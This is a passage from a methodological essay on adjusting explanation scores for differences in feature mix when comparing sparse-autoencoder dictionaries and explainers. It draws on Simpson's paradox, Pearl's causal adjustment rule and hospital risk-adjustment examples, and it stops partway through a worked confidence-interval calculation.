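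If the categories are equally hard to explain, the difficulty gap is zero, so the mix part is also zero, however different the two mixes are. Adjusting for such categories only adds noise. Small categories also add noise. Parkhamchuk and Payne's smallest groups had five features each. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.14, roughly what Paulo and colleagues' quartiles imply, the mean of five scores has a standard error of 0.06, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.

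### Circular categories

The second requirement is the easiest to break without noticing. The plainest case is when researchers build the categories from the scores themselves. Suppose dictionary E has 70 features that score 0.90 and 30 that score 0.50, while dictionary F has 40 and 60. Their means are 0.78 and 0.66. If researchers call the high-scoring features "easy" and the low-scoring ones "hard", both dictionaries score 0.90 on easy features and 0.50 on hard ones. The decomposition then attributes the whole 0.12 lead to the mix and none to quality. The same would happen, at least approximately, with any two dictionaries, because categories built this way group features with similar scores.

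Circularity is harder to recognise when features are sorted by what the explainer wrote about them. For example, explainers X and Y might be scored on the same 50 single-token and 50 contextual features. Both score 0.90 on the single-token features, and X scores 0.60 on the contextual ones. For 25 of the contextual features, Y overlooks the context and just names a token, scoring 0.50. It scores 0.68 on the other 25, so its contextual average is 0.59, slightly below X's.

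If researchers sort the features by reading each explainer's text, those 25 failures move into Y's single-token category. Y's contextual average rises to 0.68, so Y appears to lead X by 0.08 on contextual features. The two explainers also appear to have explained different mixes of features, although both explained the same 100.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | What researchers need | Main weakness |
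|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct activating tokens | Activating passages | Ignores the surrounding text |
| Activation frequency | Activity on a large corpus | No consistent relation to difficulty |
| Layer | Nothing | Useless if all the features come from one layer |
| Input-driven or output-driven | Activating passages and interventions on the model | Many features are neither |
| Human labels | Expert time | Small samples |
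| Language-model labels | Activating passages and a labelling model | The labeller may share the scorer's blind spots |
| Response to inserted tokens | Experiments on new text | Depends on which tokens researchers insert |
| Nonlocality | Gradients through the model | Relation to explanation scores untested |

Counting distinct tokens or calculating token entropy takes little compute, and both measures are related to difficulty in several of the studies above. Measuring frequency takes equally little compute, but researchers have to check in each model whether more frequent features are easier or harder to explain. *From What to How* (2025) studied a CLIP model, which links images and text, and found that features that were active more often had clearer meanings, contrary to the common assumption that sparse activity makes features interpretable. In the Boltz-1 study, however, almost none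 of the features in a high-frequency band were clearly interpretable.

Researchers can categorize features by layer, which is known exactly without extra work. This is useful when they compare explainers on features from several layers, but it can't distinguish two dictionaries trained on the same layer, because all their features fall into one category.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate input features from output features with two scores. Both use the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most when projected directly onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear among those 20. The output score measures how much more likely the model is to produce one of the 20 after researchers amplify the feature. Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma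 models. Early layers had high input scores and output scores near zero, late layers had the opposite pattern, and middle layers were low on both. Many middle-layer features would therefore fit neither category. In a comparison across layers, the categories would also mostly duplicate the layer number.

Liu and colleagues divide features by whether their input and output meanings are equivalent, different but related, or unconnected. They classified only the 215 of 250 features whose input and output descriptions both passed their tests. The other 35, which the explainer failed on, have no category. The division is informative about features, but using it to compare explainers would break the second requirement.

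People can recognise kinds of feature that no simple rule captures, but reading passages takes time. Language models can label many more features. Wang and colleagues give a language model ten passages that strongly activate a feature, without method names or activation values. The model passes the feature as "high-level" if at least six passages share a stable concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, would explain the pattern. Training methods can produce quite different mixes of features. Of 1,000 random features from each dictionary, 34.8% passed in one of the passage-based autoencoders and 17.2% in an ordinary one.

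The features that fail this test are a poor category for adjusting explanation scores, though. Some fail because a fixed phrase explains them, so they should be easy to explain. Others fail because their passages have nothing in common, so they should be nearly impossible to explain. Separating the two would help, but picking out features whose passages have nothing in common is almost the same as picking out features with low scores.

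An experiment can sort features into categories in place of a labeller. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) identified the tokens that most strongly activate a feature, inserted a few of them into unrelated text, and measured how much the feature's activity rose, in standard deviations. They classed a feature as token-driven if the rise was 0.8 or more, partially token-driven if it was 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven if it was 0.2 to 0.5. Features count as context-dependent if the rise is smaller or isn't statistically significant, so a test on too little text would add features to this category.

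### Feature nonlocality

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a continuous measure that requires no labels or explanations. It measures how widely a feature's activity depends on the text before it. Let $z_T$ be the activity of the feature at position $T$, and let $x_t$ be the vector that represents the token at position $t$ when it enters the model. The gradient of $z_T$ with respect to $x_t$ measures how much the activity would respond to a small change in that token's vector. Its squared length is the token's influence, $J_t$. Dividing by the total gives each token's share, and nonlocality is the entropy of the shares:

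$$J_t=\left\|\frac{\partial z_T}{\partial x_t}\right\|^2,\qquad p_t=\frac{J_t}{\sum_{u=1}^{T}J_u},\qquad H=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\log_2 p_t$$

The sum includes the token on which the feature is active. Take a feature that is active on "stop" in "please don't stop", counting "don't" as one token, and suppose that the gradients have lengths 1, 2 and 3:

| Token | Length of gradient | Influence | Share | Contribution to entropy |
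|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | 1 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.272 |
| don't | 2 | 4 | 0.286 | 0.516 |
| stop | 3 | 9 | 0.643 | 0.410 |
| Total | | 14 | 1 | 1.198 |

The nonlocality here is 1.20 bits. It would be 0 if only "stop" mattered and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 if all three tokens mattered equally. If the feature is active only on "stop", its token entropy is 0, so nonlocality measures a dependence on context that token entropy does not. Multiplying a feature's activity by a constant changes every $J_t$ by the same factor and leaves the shares unchanged, so researchers can compare nonlocality across dictionaries that scale activity differently.

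Lin and colleagues usually average $H$ over a feature's 32 strongest activations, each in a 128-token window, so the maximum is log₂ 128 = 7 bits. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" has a nonlocality of about 1 bit, one for relative clauses about 3, and one for expressions of uncertainty about 5. Measuring a full dictionary takes seven or eight hours on four H200 GPUs, but a comparison involves measuring only the sampled features.

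A category shouldn't depend heavily on the text that researchers happen to use. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 features by nonlocality on Wikipedia articles, on school maths problems and on Python code, and calculated the rank correlations between the lists:

| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | Wikipedia and maths | Wikipedia and code | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
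| 20 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The rankings are fairly stable in this model and less so in others. Averaged over the three pairs, the correlations were 0.67 to 0.77 in Qwen3-8B and only 0.40 to 0.61 in Llama-3-8B. Measurement noise causes part of the disagreement, so Lin and colleagues estimated the highest correlation possible given that noise. In layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, this ceiling was 0.76 and the measured correlation was 0.40, so noise can't account for most of the disagreement. These figures cover only features that were active often enough in all three kinds of text.

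Nonlocality tends to be a little higher on maths and lower on code, and it rises with depth until about the middle of the model. A comparison should therefore use the same corpus and window length for all methods. If it covers several layers, a single nonlocality cut-off would partly sort features by layer.

### How well nonlocality identifies contextual features

Lin and colleagues tested whether nonlocality distinguishes context-dependent features from token-driven ones. They repeated Ma and colleagues' insertion test on a version of Llama trained for reasoning, then drew pairs with one feature of each kind. The context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality in 73% to 84% of pairs, depending on the layer and dictionary, compared with 50% by chance.

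That is useful but far from a clean separation. The two groups' averages differ by only 0.3 to 0.5 bits. If both groups had bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, a cut-off halfway between the averages would misplace a quarter to a third of the features. The percentages also leave out the features between the two extremes, which were 33 of the 100 in one layer. All 100 were candidates for "reasoning features", selected because they are more active on reasoning text, so a random sample might give different results.

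The correlations with other measures of abstraction are weaker. Across all four of Ma and colleagues' classes, the rank correlation between nonlocality and the effect of inserted tokens was −0.39 to −0.46. Lin and colleagues also paraphrased activating passages and, separately, shuffled their tokens. An abstract feature should keep more of its activity after paraphrasing than after shuffling. The difference in retained activity had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with nonlocality across 96 features.

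Lin and colleagues don't test whether features with high nonlocality get lower explanation scores. That seems likely, because other studies found contextual features hard to explain, but anyone who uses nonlocality to adjust scores should check this first.

Their results also give a strong reason not to build categories from explanation text. A feature described as "conditional language and uncertainty expressions" has a nonlocality of 5.1 bits, while one described as "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes" has 1.4 bits. Two features with the same description, "references to specific individuals or names", differ by more than 1 bit. The nonlocality of features with similar descriptions generally varied across most of the scale, while features that write in similar directions inside the model tended to have similar nonlocality.

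### Measuring base difficulty

Once the categories are fixed, researchers can measure how hard the features in each one are to explain. Direct standardisation doesn't require this, because it uses only the category scores of the methods being compared. A separate measure is still useful for checking that the categories differ in difficulty, and indirect standardisation needs it for reference scores.

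The simplest way to measure difficulty is to run one reference explainer and scorer on features from every category and take the mean score for each category. This assumes that what is hard for the reference explainer is about equally hard for the explainers being compared. Delisle and Tan's results give reason to doubt this, because their scores for the most damaging features changed considerably when the explainer and scorer swapped roles. The reference explainer should not be one of the explainers being compared, since its strengths would then determine which categories count as easy.

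Delisle and Tan's test changes the explainer and the scorer at the same time, so it can't show which is responsible. Running all four combinations of the two models could. Averaging over several explainers makes the estimate less dependent on any one of them, but it assumes that their individual weaknesses cancel out. A weakness they all share, such as missing long-range context, would still look like a property of the features.

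*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives some evidence on how far models agree. It used intruder detection, which involves no explainer, on 56 features of a small language model. The accuracies of four larger models correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with each other and 0.77 to 0.84 with a person's. Llama 3.1 8B, which was barely better than chance, correlated at only 0.58 to 0.65 with the others. The larger models' lower correlations with the person may mean that they share some blind spots that people don't have, or may be due to noise, because the person saw only 10 to 20 prompts per feature and the models saw 100.

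Intruder detection is a reasonable way to estimate base difficulty, since a poor explanation can't lower the result. It assumes that features whose passages look alike to a judge are also easy to describe. Researchers can also use it to sort features into categories when they compare explainers. Using it this way to compare dictionaries would be circular, because how easily a dictionary's features can be explained is part of what they want to measure.

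The third approach uses synthetic features, like the functions in *FIND*. Researchers know each feature's category and correct explanation, so they can tell whether an explanation is bad or the feature has no clear meaning. Researchers who use this approach assume that synthetic features are hard to explain for the same reasons as real ones. But an explainer that fails on a synthetic function because it chooses poor inputs might do well on a real feature if someone supplies the passages that activate it.

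Features with known answers can also be used to test the judge. The Boltz-1 researchers tried their intruder test on 20 features that each respond to one amino acid. The judge got 17% right, slightly below the chance level of 20%. When they let it write up to 512 tokens per answer instead of 16, its accuracy rose to 97%. Without these controls, they might have concluded that even the simplest features in the model were uninterpretable.

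### How many categories, and where to divide them

There is no standard number of categories. A simple calculation helps when researchers divide a continuous measure such as nonlocality into bins. Suppose that scores change in a straight line with the measure and that the two dictionaries' distributions differ only slightly. The share of the mix distortion that remains after adjustment is then the share of the measure's variance that lies within the bins:

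| Equal-sized bins | Left over, evenly spread values | Left over, bell-shaped distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 11% | 21% |
| 5 | 4% | 10% |

Three to five bins remove most of the distortion. Using ten would remove a little more, but each bin would have half as many features as with five. Combining measures also multiplies the number of categories, so three levels of nonlocality and three of frequency make nine.

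The cut-offs have to be the same for every dictionary. If researchers divide each dictionary at its own quartiles, every dictionary has a quarter of its features in each bin, so the mix part is zero by definition. The real difference in mix is then counted as a difference within bins.

Using the continuous measure directly, for example by regressing scores on nonlocality, avoids arbitrary boundaries. Ma and colleagues' cut-offs put effects of 0.79 and 0.81 in different classes, but 0.81 and 3 in the same one. However, a regression requires choosing a shape for the relationship, and a straight line would fit poorly if both very rare and very frequent features were easy. Bins require fewer assumptions and give a table that readers can reweight. Publishing each feature's raw value alongside its bin would let readers try other cut-offs.

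### Agreement between labellers

If people or language models assign the categories, at least two of them should label some of the same features. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when one category dominates. If two labellers each call 90% of features single-token, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance:

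$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

An observed agreement of 91% would give (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5, only halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Published agreement figures mostly concern quality, and none of those below measure agreement on what kind of feature something is. In Liu and colleagues' study, two language models agreed on whether an output description passed in 87.1% of cases. Two researchers rated how well explanations linked input to output for 40 features, and they agreed with the model's pass decisions on 95.0% and 92.5% of them. Paulo and Belrose report a correlation of 0.87 between two people's intruder scores. The closest evidence on feature categories comes from Lin and colleagues, who repeated Ma and colleagues' insertion test and put 46, 12, 21 and 21 features in the four classes, compared with 46, 12, 19 and 23 originally. The similar totals are encouraging, but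 they don't guarantee that the same features are in each class.

Labelling errors make categories look more alike than they are. Suppose that easy and hard features are equally common and differ by 0.30 in score. If labellers put a random 10% of each kind in the wrong category, the measured gap shrinks to 0.24, and adjustment removes too little of the distortion caused by differences in feature mix. Errors that are more common for one method are worse, because they can favour that method. Labellers should therefore see the features of all methods in random order, without knowing which method produced each one.

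### Differences left inside a category

Features in the same category can differ widely in difficulty, even when they are labeled correctly. Suppose that contextual features come in two kinds, those that depend on the previous few words, which score 0.75, and those that depend on the whole passage, which score 0.50. If 80% of one dictionary's contextual features depend on the whole passage, but only 20% of another's do, their contextual averages are 0.55 and 0.70. Adjusting for the broad category does not remove this gap of 0.15, even though the dictionaries are equally good on each kind.

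*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues) studied the same problem in medical image classifiers. One model detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. In 80% of the positive cases, the patient already had a chest drain, the usual treatment. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so the model did worse on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

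They describe three ways to find such groups, and each has an equivalent for features. The first is to list finer categories in advance and label the test data with them, which finds only the groups that someone thought of. The second is to look for patterns in the errors, which is how a radiologist noticed the chest drains. For features, this would mean reading the lowest-scoring ones in a category and looking for what they have in common, which could easily miss a small group.

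The third is to search for groups with a clustering algorithm. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the images by the classifier's internal activity and compared clusters with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed-lung cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so comparing the clusters would have pointed a reader to the problem. On X-rays of bones and joints, the method largely missed degenerative joint disease, on which the classifier did much worse than average. Clustering can therefore suggest subcategories, but finding none is weak evidence that a category is uniform.

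Any division produces some differences by chance, so the researchers also compared real subgroups with random ones. They used a collection of everyday images with 20 classes, each with five subclasses. When they shuffled the subclass labels within each class, the variance in accuracy between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so random groups accounted for about a third of the original variance. It is easy to run the same check on features by shuffling the subcategory labels within each category many times and testing whether the real subcategories differ more than the shuffled ones. If researchers found the subcategories by looking at scores, the check needs newly sampled features, because the original sample would almost certainly pass.

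## Deciding whether to adjust for the feature mix

Researchers who have sorted features into categories can compare methods by the plain aggregate score or by a score adjusted for the feature mix. The two scores may rank the methods differently, even though both are arithmetically correct. Which score suits the researchers' question depends on why the methods' feature mixes differ, which they can't determine from the scores alone.

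### The same numbers with two explanations

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, makes this argument with an invented drug trial. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, gives these recovery rates for 80 patients:

| Patients | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
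| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The drug looks helpful overall but harmful to both men and women. Men recover more often than women whether or not they take the drug, and more men than women took it, which raises the overall recovery rate among those who took it. Half of the 80 patients are men. If everyone took the drug, about 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% would recover, compared with 50% if nobody did. The drug is therefore harmful, and the adjusted figures are the right ones to use.

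Now suppose the two groups are patients with normal and high blood pressure after treatment, and the numbers stay the same. The drug works by lowering blood pressure, so 30 of the 40 treated patients end up in the normal group, compared with 10 of the 40 untreated. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would ignore the drug's main effect. If nothing else influenced who took the drug, the overall figures are now the right ones, and the drug raises recovery from 40% to 50%.

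No statistical test can distinguish the two situations, because either one could have produced the table. Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick made this point in 1981 using the same data for a medical example and an agricultural one. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, likewise says that people who want the data alone to settle the question will be disappointed.

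Pearl's rule for choosing between the two figures uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To measure the effect of a treatment on an outcome, researchers should adjust for a third variable if it meets two conditions:

1. The treatment doesn't influence it.
2. Adjusting for it blocks every misleading route between treatment and outcome, meaning every route that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment.

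Sex meets both conditions. It lies on the route drug ← sex → recovery, and adjusting for it blocks that route. Blood pressure fails the first condition because the drug affects it (drug → blood pressure → recovery).

Adjustment can also create bias. Miguel Hernán, David Clayton and Niels Keiding showed this in *The Simpson's paradox unraveled* (2011), where they argue that the paradox disappears once knowledge of the subject guides the analysis. They revisited Simpson's example of patients, in which sex is a common cause of treatment and survival, and his example of playing cards, in which a card's colour and face both affect whether it has paint on it. Paint is therefore a common effect, and sorting the cards by paint makes colour and face look related when they aren't.

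Pearl explains why with two coins. You can't predict one toss from the other. But if someone reports that at least one coin came up tails, and you then see that the first is heads, the second must be tails. Grouping features by their explanation text creates the same problem, because the text depends on both the explainer and the feature, just as the report depends on both coins.

Philosophers still disagree about Pearl's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative view in which the paradox comes from a badly specified statistical model. Dong, Cai and Zhao find it somewhat ad hoc to stipulate that the paradox must be causal. These objections mostly concern what makes the reversal a paradox, so they matter little when choosing which figure to use for a causal question.

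The unadjusted average is the right one for some questions that aren't causal. If we don't know a treated patient's sex, we should expect a 50% chance of recovery, the overall rate for treated patients, because the patient is probably a man. Similarly, someone who picks a random feature from a dictionary wants to know the dictionary's average score, whatever the reason for its mix of features.

### When filtering or sampling produced the mix

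Suppose that researchers run a cheap explainer on features from the whole dictionary, but run an expensive one mainly on single-token features. The diagram is

explainer ← feature category → score

with another arrow from explainer to score, which is the effect they want to measure. The category plays the same role as sex in the drug trial, so they should adjust for it.

Filters can cause a similar problem when researchers compare dictionaries. Both the training method and the feature's category can affect whether a feature passes the filter:

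training method → passes the filter ← feature category → score

Scoring only the features that pass creates a link between method and feature category, even if the full dictionaries have the same mix of categories.

For example, suppose that dictionaries G and K each have 500 single-token and 500 contextual features. G's score 0.92 and 0.62, and K's score 0.90 and 0.60, so G would lead by 0.77 to 0.75 if researchers scored everything. They instead drop features that are rarely active, which removes 50 of G's contextual features and 300 of K's. The averages of the remaining features are

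$$\frac{500\cdot 0.92+450\cdot 0.62}{950}\approx 0.78, \qquad \frac{500\cdot 0.90+200\cdot 0.60}{700}\approx 0.81$$

and K now leads. Giving both categories equal weight, as in the full dictionaries, restores G's lead of 0.02.

Both dictionaries in this example went through the same filter, so using identical rules does not prevent this problem. The 200-activation cut-off discussed earlier would also have removed a different share of each of Paulo and colleagues' two dictionaries.

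Adjustment works only if the features that the filter removed would have scored about the same as the remaining ones in their category. If rare contextual features are harder to explain than common ones, K's contextual score is too high, and changing the weights won't correct it. If the filter removes a whole category, that category has no scores to reweight. Scoring a random sample without the filter is better where possible. Researchers should separately report how many features are never active in the test text.

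The weights should come from the unfiltered dictionaries, whose category shares researchers can often estimate with little effort. If researchers care only about features that are active fairly often, the filtered mix is the right one to use, because the filter selects the features they care about.

In some comparisons neither the aggregate nor the adjusted figure is right. Suppose researchers train one method with 16,000 features and another with 131,000. Dictionary size may change both the mix and how well features of each kind can be explained. Adjusting for the mix would not remove the second effect, so the researchers need to compare dictionaries of the same size.

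### When explainers share one feature set

If two explainers describe the same features, neither explainer affects which categories are in the set, and the categories don't affect which explainer gets a feature. The diagram is

explainer → score ← feature category

If no scores are missing, the unadjusted difference in mean scores is an unbiased comparison of the explainers on that set of features, because nothing confounds the explainer's effect on the score.

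Pearl states the general result as a "sure-thing" theorem. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely in the whole population, provided the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. Switching explainers doesn't change the features, so it meets this condition.

The size of an explainer's lead can still differ between categories. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) describes an algorithm that finds such differences by splitting data into subgroups. The paper treats unequal effects as a second cause of Simpson's paradox, besides a third variable that influences both treatment and outcome. In its hypothetical example, a job-training programme helps older members of a group but not younger ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses "Simpson's paradox" more narrowly, only for cases where the association changes in all the subgroups.

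An average over both age groups would be a poor guide for the younger group. A user who mainly wants to explain contextual features should likewise choose the explainer that does best on those, even if it scores lower overall.

Researchers may still want to reweight a shared set so that it represents a particular population. For example, they might score 100 single-token features and 100 of the other kind so that both category means are equally precise, even though 80% of the dictionary's features are single-token. The equal-weight mean compares the explainers fairly, but it doesn't estimate how well either would do on the whole dictionary. To estimate that, researchers can weight the single-token mean by 80% and the other mean by 20%.

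### When the training method produced the mix

Two ways of training an autoencoder can produce different kinds of feature from the same model and the same text. The diagram now has two routes:

training method → feature mix → score
training method → score

The mix plays the same role as blood pressure, so adjusting for it removes part of the method's effect. The sure-thing theorem no longer applies, because changing the method changes the sizes of the categories. If training produced the mixes of dictionaries A and B in the earlier example, it is correct both that A's features are easier to explain within each kind and that B's are easier to explain on average.

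The two figures answer different questions:

- **The adjusted score** measures how well people can expect to explain features of a given kind in each dictionary.
- **The unadjusted score** measures how explainable a random feature of each dictionary is.

An example the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Germund Hesslow shows why someone might want both adjusted and unadjusted comparisons. Birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause clots. A woman deciding whether to take the pill needs the net effect, including the pregnancies it prevents, so adjusting for pregnancy would give her the wrong answer. A chemist trying to make a safer pill would want to isolate the effect of the chemical.

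People who plan to read through a feature dictionary, or a random sample of it, need the unadjusted score because it shows how often to expect a good explanation. Someone looking for a particular kind of feature, such as those that track what a whole passage is about, needs the score for that category. Developers of training methods need both kinds of score to see whether a new method made features clearer or just produced more features that are easy to explain.

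The same choice came up with early Covid-19 data. A higher share of people known to have the disease died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was lower in Italy. The overall rates describe how deadly the disease was among known cases in each country, while the rates by age are a better guide to how a patient of a given age would fare.

The comparison by Heap and colleagues also belongs here, although there the mix changed because of the underlying model's training. Low token entropy is part of the difference between a randomised model and a trained one. Adjusting for it would test whether the two differ among features of similar complexity, which is a narrower question than whether explanation scores can distinguish the models.

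Adjusted scores have a further weakness when the method affects the categories. Suppose that a dictionary has 50 single-token features that score 0.90, 25 contextual features that score 0.75 and another 25 that score 0.55. The category means are 0.90 and 0.65. A new training method makes the 25 better-explained contextual features slightly narrower, just enough to count as single-token, without changing their scores. The category means are now

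$$\frac{50\cdot 0.90+25\cdot 0.75}{75}=0.85 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.55$$

Both category averages have fallen, and the equal-weight average has dropped from 0.775 to 0.70, although no feature's score has changed and the plain mean is still 0.775. The same effect occurs in cancer staging, where moving some patients to a different stage can change the survival rate of both stages without changing anyone's survival. An adjusted difference between dictionaries therefore compares the features that each method put in a category, and those features may not be equivalent. A finer measure, such as the raw token entropy, would make the problem easier to see.

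Researchers could avoid this by using categories that don't depend on the dictionaries. They could draw up a list of known concepts, as the Boltz-1 study did, and find the best feature for each concept in each dictionary. Both methods would then have the same feature mix by design. However, the comparison wouldn't measure how explainable the other features in each dictionary are.

If the adjusted and unadjusted scores rank two dictionaries differently, the ranking depends on the question being asked. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) proposes a similar approach for rankings of AI agents, labelling pairwise comparisons to separate stable conclusions from those limited by missing data, imprecision or the choice of what the score should estimate.

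### Complications that begin in hospital

Hospital statisticians have the same difficulty with complications. An infection raises a patient's risk of dying, but it counts as prior risk only if the patient had it on arrival.

Suppose two hospitals each admit 1,000 similar patients. In one, 150 patients catch an infection during their stay, and in the other 50 do. At both hospitals, 20% of infected patients and 2% of the others die, so there are 30 + 17 = 47 deaths at the first hospital and 10 + 19 = 29 at the second. If the risk model includes the infections as part of the patients' condition on arrival, the expected numbers of deaths are also 47 and 29. Both hospitals then get an SMR of 1, so the comparison doesn't show the first hospital's 18 extra deaths.

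Present-on-admission codes are meant to prevent this. Since October 2007, most US hospitals have had to state on Medicare claims whether each diagnosis was present when the patient was admitted. A risk model can then use the conditions patients already had and ignore those that developed later. The codes depend on the hospital's own records, so a hospital that records its complications as existing conditions will look better than it should.

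Medicare also measures some complications as outcomes. The quarter of hospitals with the worst record on hospital-acquired conditions lose 1% of their Medicare payments, according to *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a fact sheet from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. For a dictionary, the equivalent is to report the feature mix as a result instead of adjusting for it.

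### The dispute over poverty and readmissions

Poverty is harder to classify than an infection. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted within 30 days more often than expected. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* gives 3% as the maximum cut. The expected readmission rates account for patients' age and illnesses, but not their income.

Supporters of adjustment say not adjusting punishes hospitals for things they can't control. *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals*, which looks at hospitals that treat many poor patients, cites a study that attributed roughly 60% of the variation in readmission rates to the surrounding community. When another study it cites added neighbourhood deprivation to the risk model, safety-net hospitals performed better and other hospitals worse. Poor patients may have unstable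 housing or less help at home, and fining the hospitals that treat them leaves those hospitals with less money for care.

Opponents reply that adjusting would set a lower standard for poor patients and hide the worse care that some of them receive. Medicare gave this reason for years when it declined to adjust. A hospital doesn't make its patients poor, which satisfies Pearl's first condition but doesn't fully answer the objection. If poor patients tend to go to worse hospitals, the effect of those hospitals can appear in a risk model as an effect of poverty.

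Suppose hospitals that mostly serve poor patients readmit 20% of their patients, other hospitals readmit 15%, and rich and poor patients at the same hospital are readmitted equally often. The whole gap is then due to the hospitals. A model that compares rich and poor patients nationally, ignoring where they were treated, would still show more readmissions among the poor, and adjusting with it would hide part of the difference between the hospitals. A model that compares patients within the same hospital would show no effect of poverty. Which side is right therefore depends partly on how much of the difference in readmissions between rich and poor patients appears within hospitals.

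The US Congress chose a compromise in the 21st Century Cures Act. Since fiscal year 2019, Medicare has divided hospitals into five peer groups by the share of their patients who qualify for both Medicare and full Medicaid benefits, a rough indicator of poverty. When setting penalties, it compares each hospital's readmission ratio with the median of its group, but it doesn't adjust the ratio itself for poverty.

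The effect on penalties was modest. *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method* applied both methods to 3,173 hospitals for fiscal 2019. Medicare would have penalised 79.07% of them under the old method and 75.04% under the new one. Hospitals with the most patients of low socioeconomic status had the largest reduction in penalties. However, the standard is the group's median, so a group in which most hospitals provide poor care gets a lenient standard, as opponents of adjustment feared.

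Medicare still uses peer groups. Another CMS page titled *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, last modified in March 2026, lists each hospital's peer group and the group medians in the results that hospitals can check. The only change to the programme in the July 2026 fact sheet is a new measure of readmissions after sepsis, which will count towards penalties from fiscal 2030. But Medicare removed a "health equity adjustment" from a separate payment programme starting with fiscal 2026, according to the Wisconsin Hospital Association's *Inpatient PPS Rule Brief FFY 2026 Final Rule*.

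Interpretability benchmarks could copy the useful part of this compromise by publishing unadjusted scores and also comparing each dictionary with others that have a similar feature mix. This would require enough dictionaries to form groups, and readers would still have to decide whether one group's mix is better than another's.

### Reporting the mix as a result of its own

In their September 2026 study of passage-based autoencoders, Wang and colleagues report an explanation score and, separately, a count of high-level features. They trained two token-level and three passage-based types of autoencoder on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. All had 65,536 features and an average budget of 128 active features per input, and all were trained on the same billion tokens of text. Differences in dictionary size or training data therefore can't explain the differences in feature mix.

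The explanation score, called InterpScore, uses 1,000 features from each dictionary. A judge reads each explanation alongside four passages that activate the feature and four that don't. If $r^+$ is the share of activating passages that match the explanation and $r^-$ the share of other passages that the judge correctly rejects, the feature's score is

$$I=\frac{2\,r^+r^-}{r^++r^-}$$

An explanation that matches three of the four activating passages and none of the other four scores (2 × 0.75 × 1) / (0.75 + 1) = 0.86. An explanation vague enough to match all eight passages scores 0, whereas its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. Wang and colleagues average these scores and multiply by 100.

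The count of high-level features isn't part of this score. Features without a usable explanation stay in the total, so filtering by explanation quality can't distort it. The shares given earlier were 34.8% for the passage-based Mean-Chunk (95% interval about 32% to 38%) and 17.2% for the ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder (about 15% to 20%). These intervals account for the sampling of features but not for variation between training runs.

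Three versions of Joint-Chunk, another passage-based method, had between 29.5% and 34.4% high-level features, compared with 16.8% and 17.2% for the two token-level methods. One lucky training run is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. Some evidence also suggests that the count reflects a useful property. When the researchers removed cue words such as "wait" from passages in which someone abandons a plan and tries another, Mean-Chunk's feature for backtracking still detected 66% of the passages, compared with under 5% for both token-level methods. That test covered only one selected feature per dictionary, so it is weak evidence about the other high-level features.

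Without the separate count, Mean-Chunk's larger share of high-level features could count against it in an explanation score. Suppose high-level features scored 0.10 lower than other features in both dictionaries. The difference in mix would then lower Mean-Chunk's average by 0.176 × 0.10, or about 0.02, relative to BatchTopK's. An adjusted score would remove that penalty, but it would not show that Mean-Chunk has twice as many high-level features.

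## Computing the comparison and its uncertainty

Researchers can calculate a score adjusted for the feature mix from a table of category means. They should settle the weights before seeing any scores, because anyone who picks them afterwards can favour one method. The steps are:

1. Tabulate the number of features, the mean score and the standard deviation for each method in each category.
2. Check that both methods have enough features in every category.
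3. Compare the methods within each category.
4. Choose one set of weights for both methods.
5. Average each method's category means with those weights.
6. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with other plausible weights.

### The calculation for dictionaries A and B

In the earlier example, dictionary A leads B on both single-token and contextual features but trails in the aggregate. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each category. The within-category comparison is then:

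| Category | A: features | B: features | A − B | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token | 20 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| Contextual | 80 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.20 |

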